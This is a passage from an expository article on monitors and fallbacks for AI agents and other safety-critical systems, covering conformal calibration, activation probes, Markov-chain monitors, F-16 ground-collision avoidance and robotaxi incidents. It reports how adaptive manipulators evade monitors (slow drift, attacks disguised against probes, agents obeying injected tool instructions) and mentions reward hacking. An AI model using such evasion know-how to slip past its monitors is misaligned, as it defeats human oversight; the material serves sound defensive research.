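This was an easy test, because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong also simulated a steady stream in which only 12 percent of prompts were of the new kind. The monitor detected this change in 55 percent of runs and needed 1,421 prompts on average. CUSUM, another standard method, which keeps a running total of small deviations, detected it in every run, after 88 prompts on average.

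The false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when the harmless traffic was more varied and included computer code and creative writing. An alarm therefore shows that the traffic has changed, but the classifier may still be as accurate as before.

Whether a monitor detects a change in conditions depends on what it measures. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route customer requests. When some options became correct more often and others less often, monitors of the model's confidence and internal representations missed the change. A simple count of the options chosen in the last 50 decisions detected it in 95 to 99 percent of cases.

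Saeed and colleagues also tested whether such models can keep their error rate below 10 percent under changed conditions by declining to answer doubtful cases. One method answered only when a conformal set contained a single option, and it exceeded the limit in 9 to 14 of 27 tests. A second method, which learned to predict errors partly from two practice shifts, exceeded it in only 3 to 5. The comparison slightly favours the second method, because conformal sets guarantee how often the set contains the right answer, not the error rate among answered cases. The researchers accept that neither method can guarantee anything for a kind of shift that nobody has seen.

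### When an assumed range is wrong

Worst-case bounds don't depend on how often each situation occurs. The crude braking formula's limit of 44.1 m holds in November as well as in June if the deceleration stays above 5 m/s². On ice, that assumption is false and the limit no longer holds. Wu and colleagues note that absolute guarantees often assume an accurate model and an unchanging environment.

A false assumption is easier to prove than a drop in coverage. If the car brakes as hard as it can and a sensor measures 4.6 m/s², which is outside the assumed range, then the assumption is wrong, even if the car had plenty of room to stop. A single miss of a 90 percent range doesn't prove that coverage has dropped, because one in ten outcomes should fall outside the range anyway.

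Suppose an engineer checks 20 stops and raises an alarm if five or more ranges miss. This check detects a fall in coverage from 90 to 70 percent about three times out of four, with a 4 percent chance of a false alarm. Rare failures take much longer to detect. If the permitted rate is one miss in a million and the true rate is a hundred times higher, the first miss takes 10,000 stops on average.

The formula also applies to situations the car hasn't met yet. If the wheels start to slip at 3 m/s² during a slow stop in a car park, engineers can calculate that the car may need 73.5 m to stop from full speed on the same surface. The network's past errors don't provide this information, so its ranges stay too narrow until new errors occur or someone recalibrates it for slippery roads.

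These advantages exist only if someone checks the assumption. If the car hasn't braked hard since the temperature fell, no measurement shows whether the figure of 5 m/s² still holds. A thermometer can show when ice is possible, but it can't detect spilt diesel. Simple parts can also fail unnoticed, as the slipping ring did for 35 years.

Bailey found some indirect evidence that simplicity helps. He looked separately at six leading national laboratories, which measure both physical standards, such as mass and length, and chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon. On the curves he fitted to their results, about 6 or 7 percent of the chemical measurements differ by more than five uncertainties, compared with less than 0.1 percent of the physical ones. The same laboratories' error bars were far more reliable for physical standards than for samples of fish and sediment, where more can go wrong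 between the sample and the result.

But the laboratories also share methods for the physical standards and compare their results regularly, which Bailey considers an important reason for the close agreement. The data can't separate the effect of these practices from the effect of simplicity. Laboratories that share a method can also agree on a wrong value, as they did for the speed of light.

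## Can a simple monitor see enough of what an AI agent does?

An engineer can check an assumption only if something measures the quantity it concerns. For a car, that quantity is a deceleration or a distance. An AI agent can do harm with a line of code or a sentence in an email, and no instrument measures the danger in either. Whether a simple monitor is enough depends on how much it has to capture about what the agent's actions mean. In the easiest cases, the harm depends on one physical quantity, so the monitor needs to capture almost none of that meaning.

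### One physical fact about an engine

Some companies now use language models as maintenance agents. A neural network estimates from sensor data how many more cycles an engine can run before it fails. A language model reads this estimate and the relevant manual, then orders immediate maintenance, orders an inspection or takes no action. Someone who tampers with the sensor data can make a healthy engine look worn out, and a rule about which tools the agent may use won't detect the tampering.

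Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, base a monitor on a fact about wear. An engine with 80 cycles left now will have 79 after the next cycle. The network never reports more than 125 cycles, so the estimate for a new engine may stay at that cap for a while. After that it should fall by one cycle per cycle, and it should never rise. The monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for this engine and subtracts from each the number of cycles that have passed since. When it checks for a rise, it leaves estimates near the cap unchanged.
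2. It uses the median of the results as the expected value.
3. If the new estimate differs from the expected value by more than a tolerance, the monitor passes the decision to a person and leaves the estimate out of its history.

Suppose three earlier estimates were 80, 76 and 71 cycles, made 10, 5 and 2 cycles ago. Subtracting the cycles that have passed since each estimate gives 70, 71 and 69, so the expected value now is 70. With a tolerance of 20 cycles, a new estimate of 62 passes, while one of 20 goes to a person.

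The tolerance has to allow for the network's ordinary errors. Standard conformal calibration assumes the estimates are exchangeable, but each one uses the last 30 cycles of sensor data, so consecutive estimates share 29 cycles. Rejections can also come in runs, because the history goes out of date after the first rejection. With standard calibration and a target of 5 percent, a version of the monitor with a history of five estimates escalated 14 percent of undisturbed cases.

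Arunkumar and colleagues therefore treat the whole recorded life of an engine as one case. They run the monitor on each of m calibration engines from start to finish, note the share of estimates it escalates, and widen the tolerance until

(sum of the shares + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ 0.05

The added 1 allows for a new engine on which the monitor escalates everything. The method is conformal risk control, with the escalation rate as the loss. With 50 engines, the shares can add up to at most 1.55, an average of 3.1 percent per engine. With fewer than 19 engines, even a sum of zero is too high, so no tolerance qualifies. After this calibration, the version with five estimates escalated 3.4 percent of undisturbed cases. The guarantee applies to the average over engines, so the rate for a single engine can be much higher.

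The main test used 10,196 windows of sensor data from 100 simulated jet engines. The version with 30 estimates escalated 2.7 percent of undisturbed windows. Arunkumar and colleagues also calculated how often a hidden manipulator with a single attempt could make the agent order immediate maintenance on a healthy engine. The manipulator could do this in 52.9 percent of windows with a monitor that checks only a fixed range of possible values, and in 4.6 percent with the new monitor. The share of windows in which a manipulator could hide an approaching failure fell from 15.1 percent to zero.

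A statistical detector of unusual sensor data stopped one fixed manipulation completely, but it did worse than the simple monitor against a manipulator who knew its threshold, which is the most important test. That manipulator still succeeded in 50.4 percent of cases. The detector's score has no physical meaning, so nothing limits how far the estimate can move without an alarm, whereas the engine's own history sets that limit for the simple monitor.

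### What the engine monitor misses

The limit applies to each step separately, so a manipulation slow enough to stay within the tolerance can add distorted estimates to the history, and the expected value drifts with them. A persistent manipulator could trigger unnecessary maintenance orders in 63.8 percent of healthy windows. This fell to 48 percent when the monitor updated its expected value only at inspections every 25 cycles. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 65.5 percent because the reference was too old. A manipulator who only wants to stop the agent from working can also make the monitor escalate 96.1 percent of cases.

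A few lines of ordinary code enforce a second rule, which checks the agent's orders. It requires immediate maintenance if the estimate's whole conformal range is below 25 cycles, no action if the whole range is above 60, and an inspection otherwise. Five fairly small language models had this rule in their instructions but broke it in 41 to 65 percent of undisturbed cases, mostly by ordering an inspection when the rule required maintenance or no action. All five complied after one correction.

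The rule also prevents false documents from changing the urgency of an order, because a document can't alter the sensor data. But it enforces a wrong estimate as strictly as a right one. When the sensor data was false, harmful orders rose from 54 to 88 percent of cases with only this rule in place, because it overrode the language model's cautious inspections. With both checks, the figure was 12 percent. The rule covers only urgency. False documents that changed the part number, technician or date succeeded in 16 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent without the monitor.

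On data from a real compressor unit on the Porto metro, the monitor cut the manipulator's reach on healthy equipment from 99.8 to 10.4 percent, but it escalated 7.5 percent of undisturbed cases, which is above the target. The calibration needs 19 failures, but the records contained only two. Arunkumar and colleagues also note that the method doesn't work for a model that predicts only whether a machine will fail, because every probability between 0 and 1 is physically possible.

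### A kitchen with a few states

Some dangers develop over several steps, none of which breaks a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts a pot on the stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. The robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that checks only this rule would raise an alarm after ten minutes, when the pot may already have boiled dry.

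The monitor predicts the danger with a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from any one to any other. Experts define the states by choosing a few yes-or-no facts, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. Counting recorded steps gives the probabilities. For example, 184 steps began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, and in 31 of them the stove was on at the next step, so the probability is 31/184, or 16.8 percent.

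A transition that nobody has observed may still be possible, so Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every transition that makes physical sense. Suppose a state has three possible successors, one of them unsafe, and occurred nine times without leading to the unsafe one. The chain then assigns that transition a probability of (0 + 1)/(9 + 3) = 1/12.

The monitor then calculates the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state. Suppose a robot that has left the stove on comes back in time 90 percent of the time. Once back, it turns off the stove and finishes its task 70 percent of the time, and leaves again with the stove on 30 percent of the time. The risk u after it has left is

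u = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 × u

which gives u = 0.10/0.73 = 13.7 percent. The chance of staying safe is therefore about 86 percent, the same as in Wang and colleagues' own illustration. If the designer requires at least 90 percent, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves. While the robot is still beside the stove, its risk is only 0.30 × 13.7 = 4.1 percent, so the monitor does nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested two interventions on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini as it did simulated household tasks. The monitor either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it choose again.

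| Intervention | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and preserved 80.4 percent of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60 percent but preserved less than a fifth of task completion. The warning is the better compromise for a robot that is unsafe only by mistake, such as one that forgets to turn off the stove. But the monitor can't enforce the warning, so it offers little protection against an agent that ignores it.

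The same method predicted every violation in seven simulated driving scenarios. At the threshold that caused no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. A stricter threshold gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also caused false alarms in every safe scenario.

### What more data cannot fix

Wang and colleagues also prove that, with enough recorded runs, the chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within a chosen margin of the true value at a chosen confidence level. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs. They used 30 per task, which they acknowledge is too few, so the results in the table are experimental and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

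Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only sampling error. It compares the learned chain with a true chain that has the same states, and assumes that the robot's future depends only on its current state. Suppose half of the robot's errands are to the front porch and never take ten minutes, while the other half are to the cellar and take that long one time in five. The chain's states don't distinguish the two kinds of errand, so it gives both a 10 percent risk. More runs would only make that estimate more precise, and the monitor would still be too strict about porch errands and too lenient about cellar errands. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover "misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction".

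Experts can add the kind of errand to the chain, but each yes-or-no fact they add can double the number of states. Five facts allow 32 states and ten allow 1,024, and each state needs its own data.

The chain's probabilities describe the habits of one agent, so they may be wrong once a developer replaces the language model inside it. This makes the chain a weaker foundation than the fact about engine wear, because every engine wears out, whoever operates it, and data is needed only to set the tolerance.

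For both monitors, people could describe the danger with a few quantities. Skalse expected modest models to be enough for specifications like these, while Greenblatt's doubts were about outputs such as computer code, whose danger depends on what the code does.

### Probes that read a model's activations

To judge whether a request for code is harmful, a monitor has to account for what the words mean. It can do this with little extra computation by reusing what the language model has already computed. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless.

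In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with only 5,377 parameters beat several older language models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, on a standard test of detecting harmful content. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the monitored model, and the probes added almost no computation.

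A probe is only partly simple. Anyone can read its weights, but they apply to activations that nobody fully understands. Engineers can't work out in advance which prompts will fool the probe, so they have to measure its errors, as they would for any opaque model.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs with Gemini models that judged the same prompts. They trained most of the probes without very long prompts, which would have made training 22 times as expensive, and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. These are some of the results:

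| Monitor | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 8% | 14% | 99% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 75% | 11% | 2% | 8.6% |
| Small neural-network probe | 11% | 9% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 9% | 6% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

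The plain linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A harmful request of 200 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 gives an average of (2,000 − 800)/1,000 = 1.2 and triggers the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it. Using the highest running average fixes this, but then a single suspicious stretch in a harmless conversation is enough to trigger an alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a small neural network that scores short stretches of text and uses the highest result. It is not linear, but it still takes less than 1/10,000 of the compute needed to run a language model.

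Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the difference is uncertain. The combined system relied on the probe when its score was clearly high or low, and sent the remaining 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When another model had disguised the attacks to evade detection, the selected probe missed 42 percent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent.

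Smaller changes also affect probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe that describes activations by their similarity to fixed reference examples did so 75.3 percent of the time. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), developers who change models can reuse a probe only if the new model represents harmfulness in nearly the same way as the old one. Otherwise, they have to label prompts and retrain the probe.

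### Probes compared with language models

A language model that reads an agent's text can follow written instructions and needs no special training, but it has to process the text all over again. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared such monitors with a probe on long agent sessions. Their probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. They trained it on over a million labelled passages and set the alarm thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most about 5 percent of harmless sessions in the validation data. The thresholds then stayed the same for all tests:

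| Test | Probe | Kimi K3, a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages in agent sessions detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful single requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The first row favours the probe, which had trained on the same kind of data, while Kimi K3 had only general instructions and one attempt at each passage. The probe's training labels came from a slower procedure that makes many language-model calls for each passage, so the probe partly imitates a thorough language-model monitor while using less compute. On the tests with different data, Kimi K3 raised far fewer false alarms than the probe. The language models were also slightly better at detecting harmful single requests when Alfano and colleagues compared all monitors at low false-alarm rates.

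The probe's main advantage is that it needs little computing power. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the model's output by 4.8 percent when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6 percent when it had its own processor. It can also raise an alarm in the middle of a sentence, before the agent acts.

Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against the monitored model. With the probe, the share of attack attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But the attacker had never faced the probe, and 16 of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour still got through at least once. The researchers leave open how well the probe would work against a model that deliberately tries to evade it.

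### From a good score to a usable alarm

Researchers often judge probes by how well they rank cases, as in the test with maths problems. A good ranking doesn't guarantee a useful alarm threshold. Suppose a probe scores 100 safe cases and 10 unsafe ones. Six safe cases score highest, followed by all ten unsafe cases and then the other 94 safe cases. Each unsafe case outranks 94 percent of the safe ones, which looks excellent. But a threshold that allows at most five false alarms has to be above all ten unsafe cases, so the monitor catches none of them.

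In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92 percent of the time, but with a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained unsafe behaviour. For the main probes in the same test, thresholds meant to give 10 percent false alarms gave 18.7 to 20 percent. The sample was small, and the results do not mean that probes always fail. On two other tasks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64 and 72 percent of cases with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms.

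The more steps an agent takes, the more chances a monitor has to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 5 percent per step and the errors are independent, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1 percent of safe ten-step tasks will trigger at least one. Developers therefore have to set the threshold for whole tasks, as Arunkumar and colleagues did when they calibrated on whole engine lives. To be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of safe tasks will trigger a false alarm, developers need at least 59 independent safe tasks, the same number as in Wilks's formula for reactors. Gao had only 23 such tasks for one of the tests and set no threshold for it.

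*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026), a separate project despite its name, calibrates on whole conversations. It ends a conversation when a running score crosses a threshold. It sets the threshold using recorded malicious conversations, so that at least a chosen share of new ones will end before the first harmful answer. The guarantee assumes that new malicious conversations are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Attackers who learn how the monitor works have a strong incentive to change their methods, which could break this assumption.

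Developers use several monitors in sequence. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. This reduced the additional computation by a factor of 5.4. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

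### Which harms fit into a simple variable

A simple variable can represent a harm if the harm always happens through something that a sensor or computer log records, and if people can set a limit on the variable without knowing the agent's reasons. Examples include the distance to a wall, an engine's remaining life, the minutes a stove is unattended, the size of a payment, the number of records an agent deletes and the address to which it sends a file.

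A simple monitor can't reliably identify harmful intent from an agent's actions. A security tester and a criminal may scan the same network with the same command, differing only in that the tester has the owner's permission. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, is also hard to identify this way, because the score may look the same whether or not the model cheated. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it. For harms like these, a developer can measure how often a learned monitor fails under known conditions but can't give a worst-case bound.

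A rule based on a simple variable can sometimes prevent a harm without defining it. In one session that Alfano and colleagues describe, a user presented the destruction of billing records as a routine clean-up. Their probe flagged the request, and Kimi K3 did not. A rule that nobody may overwrite billing records without a second person's approval would have stopped the agent without any judgement about the user's motives, but it would also delay every honest clean-up. Similarly, a company can let an agent scan only networks whose owners have given written permission.

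Like the crude braking formula, these rules are conservative, since they also restrict harmless actions. For billing records, this causes a short delay. For advice, it can remove most of the benefit, because forbidding a chatbot to discuss medicine blocks good medical advice as well as bad.

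## Is there a safe action to fall back on?

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe action is still available. A car can usually brake, so its monitor only has to raise the alarm early enough. A fighter jet in a dive can't stop, and its pilot may be unconscious, but a system that pulls such jets out of their dives is one of the best-documented successes of a simple fallback.

### How an F-16 avoids the ground

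In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. Less than 3,000 feet above the ground, it automatically levelled its wings and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce Simplex-type guards. The pilot in this example is the complex controller that nobody can verify.

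The guard is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with the US Air Force and NASA. Its computer predicts the path the jet would take if it began to recover, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control. The F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre: it rolls until the wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system returns control to the pilot when the jet is clear of the ground.

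By a rough calculation, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s needs about 440 m of height to recover, if it takes one second to roll level. It loses 141 m during the roll. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5 g pull, so roughly 4 g, or 39 m/s², bends the path upwards. The jet then follows an arc with a radius of 200²/39, about 1,020 m, and loses another 300 m before it flies level.

Because the manoeuvre is fixed, the computer has to predict only one path, and engineers can check the manoeuvre in advance. The system also doesn't need a model of what the pilot is trying to do. But Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* calls the algorithms "complex", and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes the path prediction in most such systems as computationally intensive.

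### Why the system waits so long

Auto GCAS has three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot in a study of the system thought a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch it off.

The designers therefore needed to know when an intervention stops being a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time left is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

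In the example, the jet loses 212 m of height in 1.5 seconds, so the system should act between 652 and 440 m above the ground. The designers can use a crude prediction of the height only if its error bound is at most 106 m in either direction, because with a larger bound no trigger point would both be safe and avoid nuisance activations.

The first requirement covers situations where the manoeuvre itself would be dangerous. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With faulty navigation data, for example, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Under the second requirement, it must also not act during landings. The pilot has no automatic protection in any of these situations. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, or choose a smaller buffer for low flying, which gives them less protection.

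*Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, reports that the test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If those fly-ups were independent and representative, engineers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.18 percent would fail. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) cited the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch on 2 December as saying that the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service. That count may be out of date, since Lockheed Martin gives the same figures on an undated page that refers to 2020 as the future. It also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system could prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies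 a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause three quarters of F-16 deaths.

A newer guard takes over gradually. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) mix the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre. A number λ sets the mixture, from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control), and changes as the aircraft approaches a limit. They tested this on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, acceleration and location every time, even when the pilot tried to break them.

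Mixing works for an aircraft because a blend of two steering commands is also a steering command. A software agent usually can't mix actions this way, because there is no action halfway between deleting a file and keeping it.

### A wrong diagnosis after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, and one of its wheels ran over her before it stopped. It could have stayed there, according to an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Carrier Management, 2024), but it moved again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

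Exponent, which Cruise had hired, found three errors behind the decision to move, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. It therefore treated a frontal impact as a side collision. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one camera the whole time. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) explains that the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

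The car had a suitable fallback and chose the other one. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, and it is terrible with a person under the car:

| What has happened | If the car stays where it is | If the car pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| Another car has scraped its side | It blocks a lane | It clears the lane |
| A person is under the car | It does no further harm by moving | It drags the person along |

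The choice between the two fallbacks depended on the same perception software that had just lost track of a pedestrian. A cruder rule would have the car stay put after any collision until a person had checked the surroundings, which requires no diagnosis of what happened. Staying put usually does nothing worse than block a lane. It is the wrong fallback if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, for example, even if the car has diagnosed the collision correctly. But a map shows where the crossings are, so the car could allow for them without recognising a person.

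Other designers can learn from such a failure only if they hear about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, and Cruise confirms this reason in its statement on the investigation. The investigators' report then became public, and Koopman (2024) based a safety analysis on it.

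### When many cars fall back at once

The trouble with Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025 had a different cause. A power cut in San Francisco, which at one point affected 130,000 customers, knocked out the traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

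According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars requested a check at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A small change in demand can produce a long queue. Suppose ten employees answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait half an hour.

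Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so Waymo might have to free particular cars first, according to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It has since begun updating the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts.

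Waiting for confirmation is cautious and nearly harmless when one car does it at one dark intersection, and a test with one car would not have revealed a problem. The fallback caused trouble because a single event triggered it in many cars. The same could happen with AI agents, since thousands of copies of one model may receive the same confusing input on the same day. Their designers need to know how many can fall back at once before they overwhelm the people or systems they rely on.

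### Agents that learn to lean on the guard

A guard can also affect what the system behind it learns. Suppose a simulated robot gets a reward for reaching its target quickly, and a guard brakes whenever the robot comes too close to a wall. If the braking doesn't reduce the robot's reward, the reward gives it no incentive to learn to slow down. The robot may do well in training but crash as soon as the guard is turned off.

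Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents in simulation with various kinds of guard, then tested them without one. Some agents, but not all, had come to depend on the guard. Penalties for unsafe commands may prevent this, since they removed the need for the guard in the pendulum tests by Phan and colleagues.

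An agent that depends on its guard will use the fallback far more often than a competent one, so any weakness in the fallback will matter more. Designers can therefore penalise every intervention by the guard during training, and test for dependence by switching the guard off in a simulator. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guard should increase confidence in a system but cannot replace all confidence in its main controller.

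### Halting a language-model agent

An agent based on a language model can send emails, change databases and run programs. The simplest fallback is to halt it. This is safe when unfinished work harms nobody, as with a half-written report. Developers can also pause a training run, losing little except time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

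A program can send more than four gigabytes in thirty-five seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. OpenAI's frontier training has no live internet access, which limits this danger, but a company's email or coding agent often needs a connection to do its job. The thirty-five seconds also start only when someone gives the order to stop. Stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop a program that the model has already started.

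Halting can do harm when a task is half done. If an agent halts while moving patient records between two hospital systems, a doctor may find an old prescription in one system and no record in the other. Databases avoid this with transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. But an agent that works with a bank, an airline and an email account has no transaction that covers all three, so if it halts midway, it may have paid for a flight without booking it. Frequent halts also leave tasks unfinished. Under ProbGuard's strictest threshold, the household robot finished only a tenth of its tasks.

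### Asking a person

A company can instead make the agent wait for a person's approval before any action that looks dangerous. The agent leaves things as they are while it waits, which is fine for a planned change to a website but bad during an attack. Approval also depends on the person staying attentive, and false alarms make that hard when real dangers are rare.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor detects 90 percent of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on only 1 percent of the harmless ones:

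| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms are real. At two minutes per alarm, the reviews take about 34 hours a day, so the company needs more than four full-time reviewers. Each sees about two dangerous actions a day among some 240 alarms. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.1 percent of the time, and on most days there will be no sign that anything is wrong. If tired reviewers wrongly approve half of the dangerous actions they see, the whole system will stop 45 percent of dangerous actions instead of 90 percent.

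Better detection hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all ten dangerous actions would still produce 1,000 false alarms. If the company cut the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent, the monitor would produce only about ten false alarms a day, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. The false alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of real danger before an alarm has a roughly even chance of being real. The F-16's designers faced the same problem, since almost every minute of flying is free of danger, and they solved it by having the system act only at the last moment. An agent's designers can do this only if they know when the last safe moment is.

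He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour will start to approve them carelessly. Their system replaces most of this work with a panel of AI reviewers. It applies to agents that manage cloud computing, and it separates judgement from power in a similar way to the Simplex architecture:

1. The agent proposes a change in a fixed format, together with the conditions that must still hold afterwards and the evidence it used.
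2. Several AI reviewers, which can read the relevant data but not change it, vote on the proposal. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Some roles have a veto.
3. A trusted gate checks the signed votes and carries out the change only if there are enough approvals. Riskier changes need stronger support.

In tests on 500 invented scenarios, the panel let through 0.3 percent of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 percent for a single AI reviewer. The votes typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. He and Yu left ambiguous scenarios out of these safety results, although reviewers are most likely to disagree on those.

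The benefit depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If three reviewers each approve 18.5 percent of unsafe changes, all three will approve only 0.6 percent of them if their errors are independent, but 18.5 percent if they share the same blind spot. He and Yu therefore require the models to be diverse and estimate from past cases how often the models fail together. They don't claim that the panel proves a change safe. The gate is simple enough to verify, but it only checks that the vote was valid, and a valid vote can still be wrong.

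Rejecting a change is also a fallback, but it is safe only if the current state is safe. One of He and Yu's examples starts with a backup disk that is 95 percent full. If the disk fills by one percentage point an hour, the panel can reject a bad plan for making space, but someone then has five hours to find a better one before new backups fail.

### Undoing what the agent did

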